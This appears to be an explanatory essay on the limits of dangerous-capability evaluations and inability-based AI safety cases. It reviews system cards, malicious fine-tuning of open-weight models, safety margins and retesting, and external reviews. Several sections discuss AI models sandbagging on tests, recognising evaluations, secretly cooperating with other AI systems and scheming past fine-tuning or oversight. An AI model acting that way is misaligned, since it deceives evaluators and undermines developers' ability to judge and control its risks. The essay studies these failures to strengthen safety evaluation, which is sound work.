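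Developers' reports can change after publication. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 changed the effort level at which Fable 5 was reported to do best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from maximum to high. Although the test is unrelated to weapons, the correction shows that the highest setting isn't always the strongest elicitation strategy. OpenAI (2026) revised some of its alignment tests after releasing Astra and added the model's results on the new versions in an appendix to the system card, so readers can see that the two sets of results came from different tests.

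Qualifications are also lost when a report restates a test result as a claim about ability. Anthropic writes that the weaknesses it saw in Opus 5.5 "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise". Anthropic observed the model making certain mistakes in certain tests. The claim about ability also assumes that the mistakes would persist with other prompts and tools, and that a team of experts could not easily catch and correct them. Both assumptions may be true, but they need separate evidence.

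Finally, a summary or headline can drop a conclusion's qualifications, though it doesn't have to. Anthropic's executive summary includes the reasons for calling the influence test inconclusive, and it mentions "some uncertainty" about CB-2 right after the decision. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and explained that it could find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". That condition matters less for a claim that a model can do something, because one working strategy is enough to establish it. Omitting the condition from a claim that a model can't do something would turn a statement about one set of tools into a statement about all of them.

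Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both automated AI research and new chemical and biological weapons. "Below CB-2" could therefore mean different things before and after the update, so any use of the threshold needs a date. One of the report's main claims is that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and its first listed limitation is that they might have stronger ones than Anthropic believes.

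OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) makes the link between tests and thresholds easier to follow by separating evaluations used to assess the High and Critical levels in biology from "additional informational assessments". It describes the cyber tests as helping to "inform" the Critical assessment, which indicates that the scores were not the only basis for it. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol did not.

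thezvi also notes that scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly with GPT-6.2, and worries that the models may have recognised the tests and underperformed. OpenAI did find more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. A small fall could equally be chance, so it establishes neither sandbagging nor a real loss of ability. It does show why a lower score on a newer model is weak grounds for saying that the model can do less.

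### Fine-tuning an open-weight model for harm

All these problems are more serious when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because users can then remove its safeguards and train it further. When OpenAI published gpt-oss's parameters in August 2025, it wrote in the model card that a rigorous assessment should include a "reasonable range" of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Testing by prompting alone would have left out some of the most important strategies.

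Wallace and colleagues, at OpenAI, therefore trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning while it could browse the web. They also trained it on capture-the-flag cybersecurity exercises, like those in InterCode-CTF, in an environment where it could write code and act on the results. Both procedures changed the model's parameters and gave it tools, so they covered far more of an attacker's options than a set of prompts would.

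The trained models still scored below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below the High threshold in both fields. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High "even with robust fine-tuning". Without that qualification, readers could not tell whether OpenAI had tried one of the strongest strategies available, as it did, or had only prompted the model for a few hours.

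Much of the argument depends on the comparison with o3, which assumes that a model with lower scores on these tests would also be less useful for causing harm, and that OpenAI had judged o3 correctly. If OpenAI's testers had failed to elicit o3's full ability, o3 might have belonged above the threshold, and a model that scored below o3 might belong there too.

It is less clear how far the result extends to other ways of training the model. OpenAI said it had used its "field-leading training stack", so most attackers in August 2025 probably could not have trained the model better. But the parameters remain available while training methods and scaffolds improve, so the claim has to cover a growing set of strategies. The password-locked models also showed that reinforcement learning struggles when a model almost never produces a success to reinforce. Someone with expert demonstrations of a dangerous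 task might get further by training on those first.

OpenAI's second argument does not depend on gpt-oss being incapable. It ran its biology tests on other open models and found that, on most tests, at least one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Releasing gpt-oss would then add little to what an attacker could already get. OpenAI compared the models test by test, so the results don't show that any single model matched gpt-oss overall, although an attacker could use different models for different parts of a project. Wallace and colleagues conclude only that gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities" among open models. They say their results contributed to the release decision, so there may have been other reasons for it.

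The study's title is broader than its method. "Worst-case" suggests the highest risk that anybody could reach, while the experiments tested two training procedures chosen by one company. The model card's phrase, a "reasonable range" of modifications, is a better description. The abstract also refers to "gpt-oss", a family of two models, while the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion names the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. This probably matters little, assuming, as seems likely, that the smaller model is weaker.

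### Rewriting an overbroad conclusion

The evaluators in the web-server example wrote that their model "cannot" find and exploit the flaw. Suppose they had used a helpful-only version, reset the server before each trial, sampled at temperature 1 and allowed 2 million tokens per attempt. They could have written this instead:

> The helpful-only version of Model X, dated 1 September, failed to exploit this flaw in 300 independent attempts. We used one prompt and one program that let the model type commands, at temperature 1, with a limit of 2 million tokens per attempt. We did no fine-tuning. With 95% confidence, the model succeeds in less than 1% of attempts made this way. We expect the rate per attempt to be no higher for an amateur with a chat account and two weeks to try. This assumes no prompt or tool available to the amateur works better than ours, which we have not tested.

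This is about five times as long as a typical summary sentence, and a shorter version could drop the temperature. The last two sentences should stay because only they go beyond the trials. They also show the evaluators where to spend more effort. Asking several amateurs to spend two weeks on the problem would test the assumption, but running more trials with the same prompt would not.

The bound also applies only to a single attempt, and an amateur can keep trying. To claim with 95% confidence that an amateur has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, the evaluators would need a bound of about 0.05% per attempt. That would take roughly 5,800 trials with no successes, and they would still need the same assumption about the amateur's prompts and tools.

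## Safety arguments that try to cover untried strategies

The rewritten conclusion about the web server includes the assumption that no prompt or tool available to the amateur works better than the evaluators' own. A developer who argues that a model is safe to release because it can't do harm has to defend that assumption, and a broader one if attackers can also fine-tune the model or build scaffolds. Since 2024, researchers have written out what such a defence would involve, so others can check each premise.

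### From a test score to an acceptable risk

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, drew up an inability argument for cyberattacks. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at the British institute now called AISI. A developer would fill in the template with its own threats, tests and results. The main claim is at the top and the evidence is at the bottom, but the argument is easiest to follow from the evidence upward:

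1. The model scored below a "cybersecurity apprentice" on capture-the-flag exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws.
2. The evaluators elicited the model's abilities as fully as the threat requires, so the low score reflects what the model can do.
3. The exercises are good stand-ins for attacks on critical national infrastructure, and the pass mark is in the right place. The model therefore can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice.
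4. The developer has tested the easiest ways of causing serious harm. A model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones, so it would not help attackers who use conventional methods.
5. Monitoring will reveal any new kind of AI-enabled attack, and the developer will respond in time. Together with step 4, this means that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

Step 2 must address the untried strategies. Goemans and colleagues match the elicitation effort to the attacker's skill, so limited elicitation may be enough for an unskilled attacker. For the most capable attackers, evaluators should try prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning over several rounds. They should continue until they no longer see spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they stop only when no known approach would predictably produce a large improvement.

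The developer then has to provide evidence of this work. Independent reviewers read the evaluators' report and transcripts, and auditors check the company's quality management. The evaluators also follow public leaderboards and developer forums to learn how people are improving similar models.

This evidence can show that the evaluators used known methods well, but it shows much less about unknown ones. Returns may diminish because the evaluators have reached the model's limit, or only because they have reached the limit of their scaffold, as with GPT-6 Astra and the Standard harness.

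Goemans and colleagues list reasons why each step of their argument might fail, which safety engineers call *defeaters*. Two of these are that people who find a better scaffold may keep it secret, and that a government may have a private database of software flaws that it could use to fine-tune the model. They respond to both by setting the danger threshold conservatively, leaving a margin so that a better result in the real world does not necessarily amount to a dangerous capability. The argument then depends on the size of that margin, which has to cover both problems together because a government could have a secret scaffold and a private database.

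The template gives two sources of under-elicitation: evaluators may not try hard enough, or the model may sandbag. It also depends on the claim that there are no other key sources, which Goemans and colleagues leave as "an assumption unsupported by evidence". They make a similar assumption that conventional and novel attacks cover all attacks, but they explain that the two are opposites, which makes it true by definition. They give no such reason for the claim about under-elicitation.

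Suppose a diligent team uses every known method on a model that isn't sandbagging, and six months later somebody invents a scaffold that works. Neither "sandbagging" nor "not trying hard enough" covers this case. A developer could broaden "not trying hard enough" to include any failure to find the best strategy. The two categories would then cover every case, but proving that the evaluators were diligent would no longer show that they had avoided the problem.

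An unsupported assumption weakens the whole argument because every step has to hold. If a developer is 80% confident that the list of sources is complete, it can't use this argument to be more than 80% confident in the conclusion.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to estimate probabilities for the defeaters. They asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to act as experts and revise their estimates over several rounds. The panel gave a probability of 62% to limited visibility of new enhancements, 73% to attackers' private data and 19% to a model that schemes its way past fine-tuning. Ten repeats gave similar figures, but the same small model produced every estimate, so this consistency doesn't show that the figures are accurate. Barrett and colleagues also expected developers to resolve most of the defeaters with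 more work, so the figures apply to an unfinished template, not to any actual model.

### A hundred testers in place of the attackers

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most a person could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates the most the model might do on its own once deployed, when something in its inputs could bring out behaviour that testers never saw. Both rely on a substitute that should be at least as dangerous as the unknown it replaces. Testers stand in for attackers in the first, and a version of the model under test conditions stands in for the deployed model in the second.

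The human case compares labour and skill. Clymer imagines a developer who hires 100 full-time contractors to try to misuse a model. The contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to use it, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors fail, the lone terrorists should fail too.

Suppose, for illustration, that the 100 testers each work 40 hours a week for four weeks, a total of 16,000 hours, and that 50 lone attackers each work ten hours a week, a total of 500 hours a week. The attackers would match the testers' total in 32 weeks, or in 64 weeks if an hour of a tester's work is worth two of theirs. The testers can also share what they learn, while lone attackers by definition work separately. The testers are therefore a reasonable stand-in for several months of use, but the developer has to say how many months the claim covers.

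If 10,000 researchers outside the company each spend two hours a week looking for better ways to use the model, they pass the testers' 16,000 hours within the first week. They also know about many more subjects than any 100 people do. The Redwood Research post acknowledges that a developer probably can't find a substitute for the whole machine-learning research community.

Clymer argues that the testers can still keep up with lone attackers, because both can read whatever the community publishes. This is true only while testing continues. If somebody publishes a better scaffold a year after the model's release, a lone attacker can download it that day, but the testers finished before it existed. Their failure is evidence about attackers who use the methods available during testing. Clymer therefore limits the post's conclusions to "stationary" deployments, in which the model and its surroundings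 stay fixed, and recommends repeating the tests as conditions change.

### When the model itself is the threat

A hidden capability matters for misuse only if some person can elicit it. But a model that pursued its own aims might use capabilities that no tester had elicited, so hiring more or better testers doesn't establish what it could do.

Clymer considers two ways to estimate this. In one, testers prompt a helpful-only version of the model. The developer lists the reasons that version might underperform, such as sandbagging, reluctance to cause harm, or imitating what a person would write. Helpful-only training should remove habits that appear across many tasks, because they will also appear during training. It may not remove sandbagging on a few strategically important tasks, so the developer has to argue separately that such sandbagging is unlikely.

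In another safety argument, testers fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This works if a model that underperforms in the test also underperforms in training, if training penalises underperformance, and if the penalty removes it. Each condition can fail. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly uses five for training and five for testing. The model sandbags on only one, secretly cooperating with another AI system. There is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, in which case training never penalises the sandbagging and the model still fails the test. A random split would work better with many examples of each kind of task, but dangerous tasks are expensive to build.

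Human demonstrations are another weak point, because no person might use the strategy that works best for a model. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did. Training such an agent to work like a person might make it perform worse. Reinforcement learning doesn't need human demonstrations, but it may never find the best strategy.

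Experiments with password-locked models can't close this gap, because researchers can run them only for capabilities they already know how to bring out.

### Limiting the attacker and helping the testers

A developer can narrow the gap between tried and untried strategies by claiming less. The claim might cover only an amateur with a chat account and two weeks, which excludes fine-tuning and months of scaffold-building. This assumes that the developer has identified the right attackers and that their resources will not grow.

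The assumption fails when an amateur downloads a scaffold that took experts months to build. Another assumption in the template is that the easiest harms for people are also the easiest for a model. If a model is poor at simple attacks but unusually good at a supposedly harder one, evaluators who test only the simple attacks will miss that ability.

Another approach is to give testers advantages over users. Testers might have a helpful-only model, permission to fine-tune it, and a larger computing budget than any likely attacker. If they still fail, users with fewer options should also fail. This assumes that the testers' advantages outweigh those of users, such as greater numbers and more time.

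Testers can have a large advantage over users and still miss a strategy that works better. Suppose testers use a helpful-only model with a simple scaffold and succeed in 20% of attempts. A user has only the public version, which refuses harmful requests, but builds a scaffold that splits the task into harmless-looking pieces and succeeds in 50%. The testers' advantage was in avoiding refusals, which didn't make up for the user's better way of organising the work.

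Testers must also be the only ones with these advantages. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out that attackers who have a model's parameters have essentially the same advantages as the evaluators. A safety case that relies on testers being able to do more than users therefore also relies on the company's computer security. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a government. They add that a developer would struggle to compare its evaluators with a government, because government capabilities are classified.

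### A margin below the danger threshold

A developer can also require a model to score well below the level the developer considers dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this "margin of safety" with easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can complete only an early step toward a cyberattack, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that step and the full attack. The developer has to assume that later improvements in elicitation will be smaller than the margin.

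Suppose a score of 60% on a set of tests indicates danger. The developer looks at five earlier models and finds that better elicitation later raised their scores by 4, 7, 9, 12 and 15 points. It takes the largest gain, adds 5 points to be careful, and sets a margin of 20. A new model scores 40%, so it just passes. The table shows what could happen next.

| Later improvement | New score | Outcome |
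|---|---|---|
| A scaffold adds 12 points | 52% | Below the danger level |
| A scaffold adds 18 points, more than any past gain | 58% | Below the danger level |
| A scaffold adds 12 points and fine-tuning adds another 14 | 66% | Above the danger level |
| A new kind of method adds 31 points | 71% | Above the danger level |

A developer can easily overlook the combination of a scaffold and fine-tuning, because each gain is within the range the developer has seen before. The margin has to cover everything people do to the model during its use, not just the largest single improvement.

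If the next model's total gain comes from the same distribution as the previous five, it has a 1 in 6 chance, about 17%, of exceeding them all, because each of the six gains is equally likely to be the largest. A developer who set the margin at the largest past gain would need 19 earlier models to reduce that chance to 5%. The extra 5 points in the example lower the 17% chance, but the record doesn't show by how much.

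The record of past gains may be misleading. The gains are only lower limits, since further work on the older models might have raised their scores again. A new method may also be unlike anything in the record. For example, Project Naptime's 95-point gain on Meta's buffer overflow tests would have exceeded almost any margin a developer might have chosen.

A margin also shrinks as models improve. Clymer and colleagues gave evaluations of dangerous capabilities their top rating for how strong the evidence of safety can be, but their lowest rating for how well the argument extends to more powerful systems. They reasoned that a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would probably have some dangerous capabilities. It might be able to copy itself across the internet and make enough money to keep running.

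### Testing again as methods improve

If a developer repeats its tests, the margin no longer has to cover every improvement that people will ever make. It has to cover only those that appear before the next test and before the developer has acted on the result. If elicitation raises scores by $r$ points a month, the developer tests every $t$ months and needs $d$ months to respond, the margin $m$ should satisfy

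$$m \ge r(t + d)$$

With gains of 3 points a month, tests every six months and one month to respond, the margin has to be at least 21 points. The developer in the example has only 20. Testing every five months would reduce the requirement to 18.

Google DeepMind's safety framework includes a version of this idea. The company may test more often, or lower the score that triggers an alert, if models improve so quickly that its "safety buffer" looks too small. Stelling and colleagues wanted more detail on how the company forecasts improvements and ensures the buffer is large enough. They also noted that extra computing time can improve reasoning models more easily than older ones, so a buffer based on older models may be too small.

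Retesting works only if the developer learns about new methods in time and then acts. If a criminal group keeps a good scaffold to itself, the model can pass the developer's tests with every public method while the group goes on using the scaffold. Even a developer that discovers the problem may hesitate to act, because companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, as Goemans and colleagues note.

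Barrett and colleagues examined a similar plan, in which a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. For illustration, they gave the plan's three main claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. If the claims are independent and nothing else goes wrong, the plan has a 43% chance of working. The full plan had seven parts, and they calculated that 95% confidence in the whole would require 99.3% confidence in each part. The requirement could be lower if several independent lines of evidence supported the same claim.

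Retesting is a much weaker remedy after a developer has published a model's parameters, because the developer can't withdraw the copies if it finds that the model has become dangerous. The margin then has to cover the whole period in which people might use the model. At 3 points a month for three years, that would be 108 points, more than the entire scale. Gains would slow down before then, but a margin designed for six months would still be too small. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight for this reason. Retesting could still give people who defend computer networks a warning, or lead the developer not to publish its next model. The same problem arises if a closed model is stolen, since the developer can't switch off the thief's copy.

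### The argument that evaluations give no upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart think these remedies can't solve the basic problem, which is that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance. So although successes set a lower bound on what the model can do, failures don't set an upper bound.

They add that a model can learn from what it reads while working on a task. A model that narrowly fails at every component of an attack during testing might pick up the missing skills from documents it finds during use, so even all of its test failures together would not show that it can't carry out the attack.

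They also object to safety margins. A margin protects only if weaker abilities appear before the dangerous one and evaluators have time to notice them. The gap between them could be smaller than expected, so that a model passes through it between two tests. Or one advance could produce the warning signs and the dangerous ability together. For example, a better elicitation method might improve performance on easy and hard tasks at the same time.

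Barnett and Thiergart conclude that more thorough evaluation can't overcome these limits as long as it relies on observed behaviour. They make an exception for misuse, where evaluators have to consider only what people can elicit. If evaluators are consistently better at eliciting capabilities than attackers are, their failure to elicit one can be evidence that attackers would fail too. But Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that current evaluations under-elicit models or overlook important ways of attacking.

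No finite set of tests gives a strict guarantee against every future method. But a safety case could use a probabilistic prediction, such as "a group that spends $1 million on elicitation over the next two years has less than a 5% chance of reaching the danger threshold." Developers could make predictions like this about many models, let other teams try to refute them, and count how often the predictions were wrong.

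Suppose two of 40 such predictions fail. The observed failure rate is 5%, and the 95% upper limit is about 15%. This would be useful evidence, although relying on it means assuming that the next two years will resemble the earlier ones. It would also take so long to collect that many of the models would be obsolete by the time the results came in.

Barnett and Thiergart also write that a failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent. Such a failure can be strong evidence when combined with results from suitable positive controls.

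### How much evidence is enough, and against whom

The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* defends using the template for models with low enough capabilities. It describes the inability argument as what people implicitly argue whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. But confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold, because small errors in the tests or the threshold then matter more and sandbagging becomes a greater concern. At that point, a developer also needs to show that its safeguards would prevent misuse.

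Developers who use safeguards still need some inability claims. AISI notes that a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse still has to argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally. A developer who relies on monitoring needs a similar argument, because it has to work against strategies that nobody has tried.

AISI agrees with Barnett and Thiergart that failed tests don't prove inability, but they differ partly over how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 5% chance of having an undiscovered dangerous capability, and that such a capability would have a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe during the period of use. The overall risk is 0.5%, which is five times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable threshold, even though the developer is 95% confident that the model lacks the capability.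 The same confidence might be enough if the worst likely outcome were a few defaced websites.

They also have different threats in mind. The template is mainly about people who misuse a model, and Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant to such an argument. Barnett and Thiergart are more worried about a misaligned system that acts on its own. Fine-tuning might reveal abilities that people can write demonstrations of, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can write one for an attack no human has thought of.

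When a model fails badly even with generous help, the dispute matters little in practice. The model would need a very large gain to become dangerous, whoever was using it, and it is also less likely to be good at hiding its abilities. Near the threshold, Barnett and Thiergart's objections are much harder to answer. OpenAI has already placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks, and Anthropic treats its newest models as having CB-1 capabilities. The developers can no longer use an inability argument for those risks, only for higher thresholds such as CB-2, where the remaining margin is uncertain.

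### Safety cases in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind reasoned that causing harm this way would require a model to act as stealthily as the best humans and to understand its own situation. It tested both abilities with proxy tasks and concluded that the model did not have what it would need.

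Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), they judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on the tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in any form that would matter in deployment.

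The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included scaffolds, long-term memory and tools, so the argument did not specify which strategies it covered. They also found no proof that the model had not sandbagged. They noted that situational awareness is useful in a commercial product, so the company would be working to increase it, even though the safety argument relied on the model lacking it. They wanted the safety case to state what behaviour would show that it no longer applied.

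They also questioned whether causing severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. If a single change to an important system can cause severe harm, a low score on stealth tests is not enough to rule out such harm.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they judged the argument by the standards of a real deployment decision. They did not know whether Google DeepMind had used the argument to make such a decision or had meant it as research. If it was meant as research, it may deserve a milder verdict. The reviewers praised the company for making the argument clear enough to criticise.

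Other templates still contain the original mistake. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example argument that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". The supporting claim is that safety training makes the model refuse disallowed requests "across tested scenarios". Those scenarios do not cover every use, and anyone who can modify the model may be able to train it to stop refusing.

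In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) went further and considered dropping the inability argument. They built a trial safety case, based on Google DeepMind's, for a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They found that many of the defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument standing alone, and saw strong reasons to remove that argument from the safety case. The example is hypothetical, and because Barrett and Bloomfield also worked on the earlier review, the paper does not independently confirm it.

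Their trial case also had to rely on oversight of the agent's code, which could come too late. By the time the robot company discovered a danger and took the agent offline, its code could already be running in customers' robots.
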